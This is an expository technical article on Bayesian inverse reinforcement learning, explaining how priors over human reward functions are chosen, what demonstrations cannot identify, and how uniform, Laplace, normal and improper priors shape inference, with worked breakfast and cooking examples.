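# How priors over human preferences are specified when values are learned from demonstrations

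## Inferring what people value from what they do

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring what a person values from a record of what they do. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer supplies a reward function, which assigns a number to each state or action, and an algorithm searches for the behaviour that earns the most reward. In IRL, the algorithm is given demonstrations (recorded states and the actions the person took in them) and searches for the reward function that explains them.

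People can often do a task well and still fail to write down what makes it go well. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) gives the example of a self-driving car merging into heavy traffic. A designer might give the car +1 for bringing its speed closer to the neighbouring car's and −1 for doing the opposite, but this leaves out other parts of a good merge, such as how much room to leave in front of the car behind. Recordings of human drivers on similar ramps provide evidence about those parts too. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026), the largest published application of inverse reinforcement learning is in Google Maps, where researchers fitted a route-preference function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips and improved route quality by 16 to 24%.

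Systems of that size generally return a single reward function. Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give two reasons to want more than that: several reward functions can explain the same behaviour equally well, and any real set of demonstrations is limited. Bayesian IRL starts with a probability distribution over reward functions, called the prior, and uses the demonstrations to update it to a new distribution, called the posterior. Bajgar and colleagues connect this approach to three principles for beneficial AI that the computer scientist Stuart Russell proposed in 2019: the machine's only objective is to realise human preferences, it begins uncertain about what they are, and human behaviour is the ultimate source of information about them. The prior quantifies the initial uncertainty described in the second principle.

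### Where the problem came from

Russell (1998), in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*, posed the problem of determining the reward function that an agent is optimising. The observer has measurements of the agent's behaviour over time, measurements of its sensory inputs, and a model of its environment. Russell hoped for computational models of human and animal behaviour, which are hard to specify directly. He also argued that a reward function carries over to new situations better than a copy of the behaviour does, because a slight change in the environment can make the copied behaviour useless while the reasons behind it stay the same.

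Related work began earlier in engineering, where Rudolf Kalman studied "inverse optimal control" in 1964. In economics, Daniel McFadden worked out in 1973 how to infer preferences from one-off choices, and John Rust extended the method in 1987 to people whose choices today affect their options tomorrow. These communities worked largely separately, but some of their formulas turned out to be the same.

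Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, gave the first algorithms for this problem. Many reward functions fit any one pattern of behaviour, so they used a heuristic, choosing the reward function that best separates the observed behaviour from its alternatives. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, instead put a probability distribution over all the candidates. They also proved that, when the demonstrator is flawless and the observer knows what the demonstrator would do in every state, the earlier heuristic returns the most probable reward function under one particular prior, so a designer may be using a prior without ever writing it down.

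Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis (2011), in *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning*, connected IRL to preference elicitation, an established problem in statistics. Preference elicitation is the problem of determining whether a decision maker prefers some events to others, and by how much. It rests on the expected utility hypothesis, which holds that if each event has a numerical utility, the decision maker picks the gamble with the highest average utility. In most work on customers and users, the choices are static comparisons between items, whereas in IRL the person acts in a changing environment, so each choice also alters what they can choose next. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis placed one prior on reward functions and another on how a person with a given reward function behaves, and showed that the 2007 method is a special case of this model. Because the model allows for imperfect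 behaviour, it can also produce a plan that serves the person's preferences better than their own behaviour did.

### States, actions and Q-values

The standard description of a person acting over time is the Markov decision process. It has five parts:

- a set of states, the situations the person can be in;
- a set of actions;
- transition probabilities, which give the chance of each next state after a given action in a given state;
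- a reward function R;
- a discount factor, gamma, between 0 and 1, by which a reward loses weight for each step of delay.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, possibly at random. An optimal policy earns the highest expected total discounted reward. In IRL the observer knows every part of the process except the reward function and, in some versions, the transition probabilities.

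Immediate reward alone cannot explain behaviour, since people put up with dull tasks for the sake of what follows. The quantity that matters for a choice is the Q-value: the total discounted reward expected from taking an action now and acting optimally afterwards. In symbols,

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + gamma × the average, over possible next states s′, of the largest Q(s′, b) among the actions b available there.

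Suppose someone comes home hungry. A snack is worth 1 right away. Starting a stew is worth 0 tonight and 2 tomorrow, when it is ready. Neither choice leads to anything else of value. With gamma at 0.9, the snack has a Q-value of 1 and starting the stew has a Q-value of 0 + 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, so an optimal policy starts the stew.

### How reliably people choose the better action

If the observer assumed that people always take the action with the highest Q-value, one slip would rule out the person's true reward function for good. Most Bayesian work therefore uses the Boltzmann choice model, in which the probability of an action is proportional to the exponential of beta times its Q-value:

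P(a | s, R) = exp(beta × Q(s, a)) / sum over all actions b of exp(beta × Q(s, b)).

R affects the choice probabilities through the Q-values. Beta is the rationality coefficient, which Ramachandran and Amir write as alpha and describe as the observer's degree of confidence in the person's ability to pick good actions. Others write it as eta. At beta = 0 the person chooses at random. As beta grows, the probability of the best action approaches 1. For the hungry person, whose two options differ by 0.8, the probability of choosing the stew is 50% at beta = 0, 69% at beta = 1 and 98% at beta = 5.

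Only differences between Q-values affect the choice probabilities, because adding the same amount to every option multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction equally. The size of a difference matters as well as its sign, so mistakes that lose a lot of value are rarer than mistakes that lose a little. This is a substantial claim about people, and everything that follows from the formula depends heavily on it.

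Economists derive the same form of exponential formula from a different assumption. In their models, as Rawat and Rust explain, the person always takes the best option, but the choices look random because they depend partly on passing influences that the observer cannot see. If those influences follow the extreme value distribution, the exponential formula follows exactly. So one stray snack could be a mistake, or it could be a good decision on an evening when the person was unusually tired.

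The two accounts differ when a person makes a series of choices over time. The economists' Q-values allow for hidden influences on future choices, whereas the ordinary Q-values of Bayesian IRL assume that all future choices will be perfect, even though in the same model the person can make a mistake at every step. Rawat and Rust rightly count this as an inconsistency, though it makes no difference when the current choice doesn't affect the future.

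Bajgar, Abate and colleagues (2024), in *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, mention other choice models, including one that scores whole sequences of actions by their total reward and one in which the person acts perfectly apart from occasional lapses. An observer can use any of these without changing the rest of the method. The harder objection is that human planning departs from rationality in systematic ways, as Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) stress in *Impossibility of deducing preferences and rationality from human policy*, and random noise around the best action does not describe these departures.

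### Bayes' rule for reward functions

With a choice model in hand, Bayes' rule turns a prior into a posterior. Writing D for the demonstrations,

P(R | D) = P(D | R) × P(R) / P(D).

The likelihood, P(D | R), is the probability that a person with reward function R would have acted as recorded. Under the Boltzmann model it is a product with one factor for each recorded action. This product is valid if the person's policy stays the same throughout the record and each choice is independent of the others given the Q-values. The full probability of the record also includes the probabilities of the environment's transitions between states, but these don't depend on R, so they cancel in the posterior.

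P(R) is the prior. P(D), the evidence, is the average of the likelihood over all reward functions, weighted by the prior. Dividing by P(D) makes the posterior sum to one. P(D) is usually hard to compute, but many algorithms only compare two candidate reward functions at a time, and P(D) cancels in the ratio of their posteriors.

In the hungry person example, suppose the observer does not know how much the person enjoys stew. The observer's prior gives a 20% probability that stew is worth 2 to this person and an 80% probability that it is worth 0.5. With beta at 1, someone who values stew at 2 starts one with probability 0.69. For someone who values it at 0.5, the Q-value of the stew is 0.45 and the probability falls to 0.37. If the person starts a stew, the evidence is 0.2 × 0.69 + 0.8 × 0.37, about 0.43, and the posterior probability that stew is worth 2 rises from 20% to 32%. If the person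 does so three evenings in a row, it rises to 63%. An observer who had started at 50% would have reached 65% after the first evening.

The prior matters for two reasons under Bayes' rule. First, a reward function with prior probability zero keeps probability zero, however many demonstrations are observed. The method therefore cannot learn a person's values if they lie outside the prior's support, which is the set of reward functions it gives nonzero probability. Second, when two reward functions make the demonstrations equally likely, the ratio of their posterior probabilities equals the ratio of their prior probabilities, and more data of the same kind will not change it.

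### Two ways of giving a prior

Some priors come as formulas. An explicit prior has a density that the designer can compute for any reward function. Ramachandran and Amir suggest, for environments in which most states matter little, a bell curve centred on zero for the reward r of each state:

density(r) = exp(−r² / (2 × sigma²)) / (sigma × √(2π)).

Sigma sets how large the designer expects rewards to be. With sigma at 1, a reward of 3 has about 1/90 the density of a reward of 0. If the designer treats the rewards of different states as independent, the density of a whole reward function is the product of the densities for its states. A computer can calculate this density for any candidate reward function, including ones no one has thought of.

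For other values, a prior is hard to write as a formula. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant that helps a player build a house in a setting based on the game Minecraft. Only the player knows the design. The unknown reward function is defined by the finished house, a three-dimensional grid of blocks, with +1 for each correct placement or removal and −1 for each incorrect one. There are on the order of 10^400 possible goals, compared with fewer than 20 in earlier studies of this kind. It would be very hard to write a formula that gives sensible houses a high probability and heaps of random blocks a low one, so Laidlaw and colleagues drew a house at random from a collection for each training episode. They kept a separate set for testing whether the assistant could help with houses it had not seen.

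A folder of finished house designs is a sampled prior. The designer can draw examples from it, but has no density for computing the prior probability of an arbitrary new house. The examples reflect regularities in walls and roofs that nobody had to state. A prior written as a formula, such as a bell curve, can usually be sampled too, but it also provides a density. Whether a density is available determines which inference methods can be used.

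### Tea or coffee

A much smaller case is enough to show what a prior does, and it can be worked by hand. Each morning a person chooses tea or coffee. Let d be the reward of tea minus the reward of coffee, so that a positive d means the person prefers tea. This morning's drink has no effect on tomorrow's options. Whatever the future holds is therefore the same after either choice and cancels, and the difference between the two Q-values is simply d. With beta set to 1, the Boltzmann model becomes

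P(tea) = 1 / (1 + exp(−d)).

| d | Probability of tea on a given morning |
|---|---|
| −1 | 27% |
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 73% |
| 2 | 88% |
| 3 | 95% |
| 4 | 98% |

Each extra unit of d multiplies the odds of choosing tea by about 2.7. Each unit adds less to the probability as d grows, so someone with a d of 3 is already hard to tell from someone with a d of 4.

The observer first sees the person take tea on five mornings out of five. A later record has tea on 48 mornings out of 50. The mornings are independent once d is fixed, so the observer needs only the counts. If p is the probability of tea on a given morning, the likelihood is p^5 for the first record and p^48 × (1 − p)^2 for the second.

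A prior on d is missing. An explicit prior could be a bell curve over d, centred on zero if the designer has no reason to expect the person to prefer either drink. A sampled prior could be a list of d values estimated for other tea and coffee drinkers.

### The order of the decisions

Before choosing a prior, the designer has to settle what the reward may depend on. In the breakfast case it depends on the drink alone, so the model can't accurately describe a person who likes coffee only on cold days. The designer then needs a choice model, at least a provisional one, because without it the record gives no information about d. These two decisions determine which differences between reward functions the behaviour could reveal. It helps to identify those differences early, because the posterior on the remaining ones will be the same as the prior.

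Next, the designer writes the prior as a formula or collects it as samples, and picks a computation method to match. Setting beta to 1 was convenient, but a designer who does not know how reliably a person chooses also needs a prior over beta. Finally, the designer decides how to test the result against people whose values the designer has some other way of knowing, and how the system should act on the remaining uncertainty.

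## Working out what behaviour cannot reveal

The feasible set contains all the reward functions that explain the observed behaviour equally well under the assumed choice model. To find it, researchers usually assume an unlimited record of behaviour, so the observer knows exactly how often the person takes each action in each state. More data of the same kind would not remove any ambiguity that remains.

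### A reward function that explains everything

An observer who assumes that people always act optimally can explain any behaviour with a reward function that is zero everywhere, because every policy then earns a total of zero and is therefore optimal. A reward of 7 everywhere works equally well. Such constant reward functions don't predict any particular behaviour, and they also turn up in practice. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) point out in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* that a program searching for any reward function consistent with the behaviour may return a constant one, depending on how it breaks ties.

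The Boltzmann choice model removes this solution. If tea and coffee are worth the same, the person picks at random, and five teas in a row have a probability of 1/32, about 3%. If tea is worth 3 more than coffee, the probability is 78%. Mistakes are informative because the model makes worse mistakes rarer. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar effect when people compare pairs of recorded behaviours. Comparisons with Boltzmann noise leave less ambiguity about the reward than perfect comparisons do, because they show both which option is better and by how much. The gain depends on people's errors having exactly the assumed form. It also requires a known beta, because doubling beta and halving every reward leaves the choice probabilities unchanged.

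### Changes that leave Boltzmann choices alone

Even when beta is known, some changes to the reward function have no effect on behaviour. The simplest is to add a constant c to the reward of every action in every state. Whatever the person does, they collect an extra c at each step, worth c + gamma × c + gamma² × c + …, or c / (1 − gamma), in total. Every Q-value therefore rises by the same amount, and the Boltzmann probabilities do not change.

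Potential shaping is a more general change. Give each state s a number Phi(s), called its potential, and replace the reward for moving from s to s′ with

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + gamma × Phi(s′) − Phi(s).

The person receives the discounted potential of the state they enter and pays the potential of the state they leave. Along any path, what they receive on entering a state cancels what they pay on leaving it, and only the payment for the starting state is left over. Hence

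Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Phi(s).

Substituting this into the definition of the Q-value confirms it, because the −gamma × Phi(s′) in the future value cancels the +gamma × Phi(s′) in the new reward. The amount subtracted, Phi(s), depends on the state but not on the action, so the differences between the Q-values of the actions in a state do not change.

For the hungry person, starting a stew was worth 0 tonight and eating it was worth 2 tomorrow, against 1 for a snack tonight. If the state of having a stew ready is given a potential of 1, starting the stew becomes worth 0.9 and eating it becomes worth 1. The Q-value of starting is 0.9 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.8, the same as before. From these choices, an observer can't tell someone who cooks only for the meal from someone who enjoys cooking and likes the meal half as much.

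If the reward may depend on the next state, it can change in another way without affecting behaviour. Only the average reward over the possible next states enters the Q-value, so the observer can raise the reward for a lucky outcome and lower it for an unlucky one, as long as the average stays the same. Skalse and colleagues call this S′-redistribution. They proved that, in a known environment, potential shaping and S′-redistribution are the only changes to the reward that preserve a Boltzmann policy. A record of behaviour, unlike the full policy, also doesn't determine the rewards in situations the person can never reach.

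### The feasible set in formulas

If people act optimally, inequalities define the feasible set. A policy pi is optimal when no change of action in any state would improve on it:

Q_pi(s, a) ≤ V_pi(s) for every state s and action a.

Here V_pi(s) is the expected total discounted reward from s under pi, and Q_pi(s, a) is the total from taking a once and following pi afterwards. With pi fixed, both sides are weighted sums of rewards, so each condition is a linear inequality. Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization*, writes the inequalities out for costs that depend only on the state. For rewards, they become

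(P_pi − P_a) (I − gamma × P_pi)^(−1) R ≥ 0 for every action a.

R is the list of state rewards, P_pi and P_a are the tables of transition probabilities under the policy and under action a, and I is the identity matrix. The inverse matrix times R gives V_pi. The inequality therefore requires that, in every state, the policy leads on average to states at least as valuable as action a does.

For someone who always cooks, the condition is r(start) + 0.9 × r(eat) ≥ r(snack). This holds if they love stew, but also if they are indifferent to stew and loathe snacks. In *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025) describe the general pattern, in which a person who walks from A to B may like B or dislike A. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number also preserves such inequalities, so optimal behaviour doesn't reveal how strong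 a preference is.

Under maximum-entropy behaviour, the feasible set has an exact formula. In this model, the person earns a bonus for keeping their actions varied, with a weight lambda that plays the part of 1/beta. The choice probabilities keep their exponential form, but the Q-values now allow for randomness in later choices, as the economists' Q-values do. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, proved that the reward functions producing a given policy pi, in which every action has some probability, are exactly those of the form

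R(s, a) = lambda × log pi(a | s) + v(s) − gamma × the average of v(s′) over next states.

The observer may choose any number v(s) for each state, and that number is then the state's value to the person. With 100 states and 5 actions in each, there are 500 rewards to find. The policy gives only 400 independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state must sum to one. That leaves 100 numbers free, one for each state. The ordinary Boltzmann model leaves the same freedom. Its formula differs only in dividing pi(a | s) by the probability of the most likely action in that state.

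### When the ambiguity does harm

Skalse and colleagues stress that ambiguity is harmless if every feasible reward function leads to the same result when used. A system that plans in the environment where it watched the person can usually use any reward function in a Boltzmann feasible set, since they all have the same optimal policies there.

The two people can behave differently in a new environment. Suppose the pot now burns the stew half the time, leaving nothing to eat. For the person who cooks only for the meal, starting a stew has a Q-value of 0.9 × 0.5 × 2 = 0.9, less than the snack's 1. For the person who enjoys cooking, it is 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.5 × 1 = 1.35. With beta at 1, both used to cook on 69% of evenings, but now the first cooks on 48% and the second on 59%.

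This is consistent with the well-known 1999 result that potential shaping preserves optimal behaviour in every environment, because that result applies when the extra reward stays tied to the next state. If the second person got the 0.9 only when the stew survived, the Q-value of cooking would be 0.45 + 0.45 = 0.9, the same as for the first person. In the original kitchen every stew survived, so no one could tell from the record whether the reward came from the cooking or from the surviving stew.

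Skalse and colleagues proved a stronger version. If rewards can depend on the next state, then wherever the transition probabilities change, a reward function that fits the old behaviour perfectly can have any average reward in the new environment. However, Rawat and Rust cite work from 2021 and 2026 showing that certain narrower predictions about new situations hold across the whole feasible set.

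### How the prior fills the gap

The consequence for Bayesian IRL follows from one line of algebra. Split the reward function into a part u, which determines the choice probabilities, and a part w, which has no effect on them. The likelihood depends only on u, so Bayes' rule gives

P(w | u, D) = P(w | u).

Once u is known, the demonstrations D add no information about w. Learning can therefore change beliefs about w only by changing beliefs about u, and only if the prior links the two. If u and w are independent under the prior, the posterior on w equals the prior on w after any amount of data.

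Let t be the reward of tea at breakfast and c the reward of coffee. The choices depend only on the difference, d = t − c, and not on the sum, m = t + c. Suppose the designer gives t and c independent normal priors with mean 0 and variance 1. Then d and m each have variance 2, and their covariance is Var(t) − Var(c) = 0. Because d and m are jointly normal, zero covariance makes them independent, so the variance of m stays at 2 however many breakfasts are observed.

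Beliefs about each drink do change, because t = (m + d)/2 and c = (m − d)/2. Once a long record has fixed d at 3, the observer expects tea to be worth 1.5 and coffee −1.5, each with variance 1/2. If having no drink has a reward of 0, the observer is 98% sure that the person would rather have nothing than coffee, despite never having seen the person make that choice. Someone who likes coffee, but values tea 3 more, would produce the same record.

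Now give t and c independent Laplace priors, with density proportional to exp(−|r|). A Laplace density has a sharp peak at zero and heavier tails than a bell curve. The joint density is proportional to exp(−(|t| + |c|)), and |t| + |c| always equals the larger of |m| and |d|. So, given d, the density of the sum is proportional to

exp(−max(|m|, |d|)).

This is flat between −|d| and |d| and falls exponentially on either side. When d is 3, the observer considers three explanations equally probable: tea at 3 and coffee at 0, tea at 0 and coffee at −3, or an even split with tea at 1.5 and coffee at −1.5. Under the normal priors, the even split has about nine times the density of either other explanation.

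| Difference d, once known | Variance of the sum, normal priors | Variance of the sum, Laplace priors | Probability that the sum is between −d and d, Laplace priors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 0% |
| 1 | 2 | 2.7 | 50% |
| 3 | 2 | 6.5 | 75% |

Before any breakfasts are observed, the variance of the sum under the Laplace priors is 4. Learning that d is 0 halves the variance, and learning that d is 3 raises it by more than half. The likelihood is the same for both priors, so these changes come from the Laplace prior alone. The inference is sound if people's tastes really follow that prior, but a designer could easily mistake the change in the posterior on the sum for evidence from the breakfasts.

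### Picking one reward function by a rule

Many algorithms return a single reward function and do not report the rest of the feasible set. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* uses the maximum margin rule, a heuristic for separating the observed behaviour from its alternatives. Shehab and colleagues relate this rule to opportunity cost, the value a person gives up by choosing one thing over another, because it assumes that the person would have lost as much as possible by acting differently.

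Larger rewards give larger margins, so the rule also needs a limit on the rewards, and the choice of limit strongly affects the rewards it infers. For someone who always takes tea, a range from −1 to 1 gives tea 1 and coffee −1, which looks like a dislike of coffee. With a range from 0 to 1, coffee gets 0 and the apparent dislike disappears. Rawat and Rust relay another objection, raised by Ziebart and colleagues in 2010, that the rule treats the demonstrated behaviour as clearly better than the alternatives, while real demonstrations are noisy and sometimes poor. Choi and Kim, in *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed that several rules of this kind amount to hidden priors.

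Another rule restricts what the reward may depend on. Adversarial IRL, a method from 2018, trains one network to represent the reward and a second to absorb any potential shaping. Rawat and Rust explain that it recovers the reward up to a constant if the environment is deterministic and the true reward depends only on the state. In one experiment they describe, a simulated four-legged ant lost the use of two legs after training. It developed a new crawling gait with the reward from adversarial IRL, whereas an ant trained by an imitation method failed completely. If the reward also depends on actions, as it does for people who enjoy cooking for its own sake, changes in one network can offset changes in the other, and the reward becomes ambiguous again.

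### Keeping the whole set

Krishnamurthy argues against picking a single utility function. If a buyer always chooses the best affordable option, any increasing transformation of their utility function predicts the same purchases, so a single estimate has little meaning, but a set of estimates still gives a range of predictions. The approach comes from revealed preference theory in economics, where the observer records prices and purchases. A theorem by Sydney Afriat provides inequalities that have a solution exactly when some utility function explains every purchase, and each solution gives one such function. If there is no solution, the buyer was not maximising any fixed utility function, which an algorithm that always returns its best fit could miss.

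Kim and colleagues build a feasible set from several people who share the same true reward function and all act imperfectly. Each person has a declared bound, epsilon, on how far their behaviour falls short of the best possible. A reward function stays in the set if it implies that no one's shortfall exceeds their bound. Suppose someone has tea on 80% of mornings and coffee on the rest, with a bound of 0.1 per morning, and let d be the reward of tea minus the reward of coffee. If tea is better, the average shortfall is 0.2 × d, so d is at most 0.5. If coffee is better, it is 0.8 × |d|, so d is at least −0.125. Adding a second person, who has tea on 95% of mornings with a bound of 0.01, narrows the range to between −0.01 and 0.2.

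Adding more people can only shrink the set. Kim and colleagues also proved that it can narrow towards the reward functions that make the ideal policy optimal, even when nobody's behaviour is close to ideal, provided that the demonstrations together have broad enough coverage. The method needs no model of how people make mistakes, but it does need valid bounds, because one that is too strict can permanently exclude the true reward function. Indifference (d = 0) always stays in the set, since an indifferent person loses nothing by any choice. The method does not learn the sum of the rewards either, because it fixes that sum at 1 in advance.

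A system that keeps the whole set of feasible reward functions must still choose a policy. One option is to choose the policy with the smallest worst-case loss across the set. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, object that this can be too cautious and hard to compute. The feasible set is also unbounded, so the designer has to impose a bound, with unclear effects on the result.

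### Taking the centre of the set

Lazzati and Metelli prefer the average. Total reward is a weighted sum of individual rewards, so the policy with the smallest average loss over a set of reward functions is the optimal policy for their average, or centroid. The average still depends on where the designer cuts off the set. A natural choice is to let every reward range evenly from −1 to 1, but they proved that this favours some policies: one policy can be optimal over a larger share of the reward functions than another. They instead limit the value of each state and the loss from each action relative to the best one, which gives all the relevant policies equal shares. The centroid then has a simple form, up to scale and an added constant:

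- for optimal behaviour, 1 for the action the person took in each state they visited and 0 for the other actions there;
- for maximum-entropy behaviour, log pi(a | s);
- for Boltzmann behaviour, the log of pi(a | s) divided by the probability of the likeliest action.

Setting v to zero in every state in Cao and colleagues' formula gives the maximum-entropy centroid. Rawat and Rust use the same expression as their example of a trivial estimate, one that fits the behaviour perfectly but differs from the true reward. It describes a person who values only the actions themselves, not where they lead. In Lazzati and Metelli's simulations on a 10-by-10 grid, the arrow actions were reversed in the new environment, and the resulting policies tended to replay the demonstrated actions. That is right only if the person cared about the actions rather than where they led. Lazzati and Metelli present their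 distribution as a mathematical tool and don't claim that people's values follow it.

If every reward function in a feasible set makes a policy optimal, their average does too, because the conditions for optimality are linear inequalities in the reward, and an average of solutions is also a solution. The mean of a posterior can fall outside the feasible set, because the posterior also gives some probability to reward functions that don't fit the behaviour. Choi and Kim show this with five states in a row. One action moves right with probability 0.6 and left with probability 0.4, and the other returns to the left end. The reward is 1 at the right end and 0.1 at the left end, so trying to move right is always best. Even though they centred the prior on the true rewards, the posterior mean made the wrong action optimal at the left end. The MAP estimate, the single reward function with the highest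 posterior density, gave the right policy.

### Watching people in several environments

A change of environment causes trouble after learning, but during learning it can supply the missing information. Suppose the observer watches the person who cooks only for the meal, first with the reliable pot and then with the one that burns half the stews. The two records give two equations:

r(start) + 0.9 × r(eat) − r(snack) = 0.8

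r(start) + 0.45 × r(eat) − r(snack) = −0.1

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives 0.45 × r(eat) = 0.9, so eating the stew is worth 2. This rules out the explanation that the person enjoys cooking and values the meal at 1. Only a constant added to both r(start) and r(snack) remains unknown.

Cao and colleagues proved the general result for maximum-entropy behaviour. Two records with the same reward function determine it up to a constant if the transition probabilities or discount factors differ enough. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes how this can fail. If one potential in the first environment and another in the second turn the reward function into the same new function, both records fit the old and new functions equally well.

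Environments that differ only slightly are nearly as bad. If the second pot burned 1% of stews, the subtraction would leave 0.009 × r(eat), and an error of 0.05 in the measured difference would become an error of more than 5 in the value of the meal. If it burned half the stews, the same error would become 0.11. Full identification is not always necessary, though. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) considers several experts who share a reward function. Rawat and Rust report that it gives a condition under which the learned reward carries over to new environments even if the experts' behaviour does not fully identify it.

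Watching a person act under a deadline can take the place of watching them in a second environment. Cao and colleagues showed that changes in the person's choices as the deadline approaches can determine the reward up to a constant, if rewards stay the same over time, the observer knows the final payoff, and the person's actions lead to varied enough paths. Shehab and colleagues let rewards change over time, which brings the ambiguity back at every step. They reduce it by assuming that rewards change rarely or depend on few features.

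All these methods assume that the person has the same values in every record and understands each environment. A cook who had not noticed the faulty pot would keep making stews, and the observer would conclude that the cook loved cooking.

### Fixing a reference point

Economists who study dynamic choices often have one record of behaviour and cannot run an experiment, so they fix some rewards in advance. In each state they choose an anchor action and assume they know its reward, often zero. Behaviour leaves exactly one number per state undetermined, so these assumptions let them calculate all the other rewards. Rawat and Rust describe a 2026 study of people reading serial fiction in which the anchor was quitting. The researchers assumed that a reader who quits gets zero reward from then on, which let them separate the appeal of the next chapter from the expected appeal of the chapters after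 it.

Assigning zero reward to quitting a serial is plausible. Many other anchors are less plausible, and Rawat and Rust call the assumption "far from innocuous". A model with a wrong anchor still fits the observed behaviour perfectly, but its rewards are wrong and its predictions about new situations may be too. In Bayesian terms, an anchor is a prior with no uncertainty along the directions in which the likelihood is constant.

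The table below compares the methods using the person who has tea on 95% of mornings. With beta at 1, d is 3 under every method. The last column shows how often the person would accept coffee if the only alternative were no drink, worth 0, assuming the rewards are correct.

| Method | Tea | Coffee | Accepts coffee over no drink |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor, with coffee set to 0 | 3 | 0 | 50% |
| Mean under independent normal priors | 1.5 | −1.5 | 18% |
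| Centroid for Boltzmann behaviour | 0 | −3 | 5% |

The breakfasts fit all three rows equally well, so the differences in the last column come entirely from the designer's choice of method.

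## Writing the prior as a formula for each state's reward

The simplest explicit prior treats the states' rewards as independent draws from one distribution, so the density of a whole reward function is the product of the densities of its individual rewards. Ramachandran and Amir defend this choice, when nothing is known to link the states, by the principle of maximum entropy, under which a prior should add no structure beyond what the information supports. They also let the reward depend only on the state, because demonstrations usually hold little information about the value of individual actions and a more detailed reward function might fit noise.

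An independent prior assumes that how much someone likes stew is no evidence of whether they like soup. This assumption is often wrong, and Ramachandran and Amir got better results in simulated adventure games with an Ising prior, which links neighbouring states.

For the density, they suggest a uniform distribution over a fixed range, a flat one over all real numbers, a normal, a Laplace, or a two-peaked Beta. Their printed Laplace formula integrates to 2, and their Beta formula lacks its normalizing constant. The versions below correct both. These errors don't affect comparisons between two reward functions under the same prior, because the constant cancels. They would affect comparisons between two priors by their evidence, since the Laplace error grows to a factor of 2^100 over 100 states.

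### Equal weight up to a limit

The uniform prior has a constant density between two bounds:

density(r) = 1 / (2 × Rmax) for r between −Rmax and Rmax, and 0 elsewhere.

Ramachandran and Amir recommend a uniform prior to a designer who is "completely agnostic", and it became a common default. *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017), for example, assumes one and leaves the effect of other priors to future work.

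The tea drinker example shows how strong an assumption a uniform prior can be. Suppose the designer makes d, the reward of tea minus the reward of coffee, uniform between −10 and 10. The prior then implies that half of all people have a d above 5 or below −5, and so choose the same drink on more than 99% of mornings. Few designers who chose this prior for its neutrality would accept that implication.

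The bound also does a lot of work when the record is one-sided. After five teas out of five, the likelihood p^5 keeps rising as d grows, so the MAP estimate is whatever upper bound the designer typed in. The rest of the posterior moves with the bound too:

| Record | Probability that d is above 3, bound at 5 | Probability that d is above 3, bound at 10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 35% |
| 5 teas of 5 | 61% | 85% |
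| 48 teas of 50 | 67% | 68% |

The two coffees in the longer record rule out very large values of d, and after that the bound hardly matters.

A designer could equally express agnosticism by making p, the probability of tea, uniform between 0 and 1. This gives d a density of p × (1 − p), which peaks at d = 0, and after five teas the MAP estimate of d is 1.79 instead of the upper bound. A "uniform" prior is therefore defined only once the designer specifies which quantity is uniform.

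Lazzati and Metelli work out a case in which a uniform prior over rewards is uneven over behaviour. The case is equivalent to a person choosing whether to stay at home, where there is one thing to do, or move permanently to a place with two things to do. If the person is patient enough (gamma close to 1), they stay only when the reward at home is higher than both of the others. With three independent rewards from the same distribution, this happens with probability 1/3. There are four policies, one for each combination of choices in the two places. The two that stay at home have probability 1/6 each and the two that move have probability 1/3 each, whereas a uniform prior over policies would give each 1/4.

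Only the order of the three rewards matters here, so normal and Laplace priors give the same fractions. Lazzati and Metelli count the imbalance as a bias, and it is one if the goal is to assume nothing about the demonstrator, as theirs is. But the imbalance seems reasonable as a belief about people, since a place with more to do is more likely to have something a given person enjoys.

### Why the range cannot be infinite

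For a designer who would rather not choose Rmax, Ramachandran and Amir suggest trying the flat prior P(R) = 1 for every possible reward function. This prior is improper, meaning its total probability is infinite. Some improper priors still give a proper posterior, but this one never does.

Adding the same constant c to every reward leaves the Boltzmann choice probabilities unchanged, so

P(D | R + c) = P(D | R) for every c.

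With a flat prior, the observer computes the evidence P(D) by integrating the likelihood over all reward functions, including all values of c from minus infinity to infinity. The likelihood is a positive constant as c varies, so the integral is infinite, and Bayes' rule has to divide by it. A longer record can change that constant, but the likelihood still doesn't depend on c, so the integral stays infinite. Lazzati and Metelli reject the flat prior for the same reason. A sampling algorithm that only compares pairs of reward functions would still return numbers, but they would depend on where it started and how long it ran.

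Fixing one reward, say coffee at 0, removes the constant shift and leaves only d. A flat prior on d then gives a proper posterior for the breakfast record of 48 teas out of 50, because the integral of p^48 × (1 − p)^2 over all d is 1/2352. For the record of five out of five, the posterior is still improper, because the likelihood approaches 1 as d grows and the integral is infinite.

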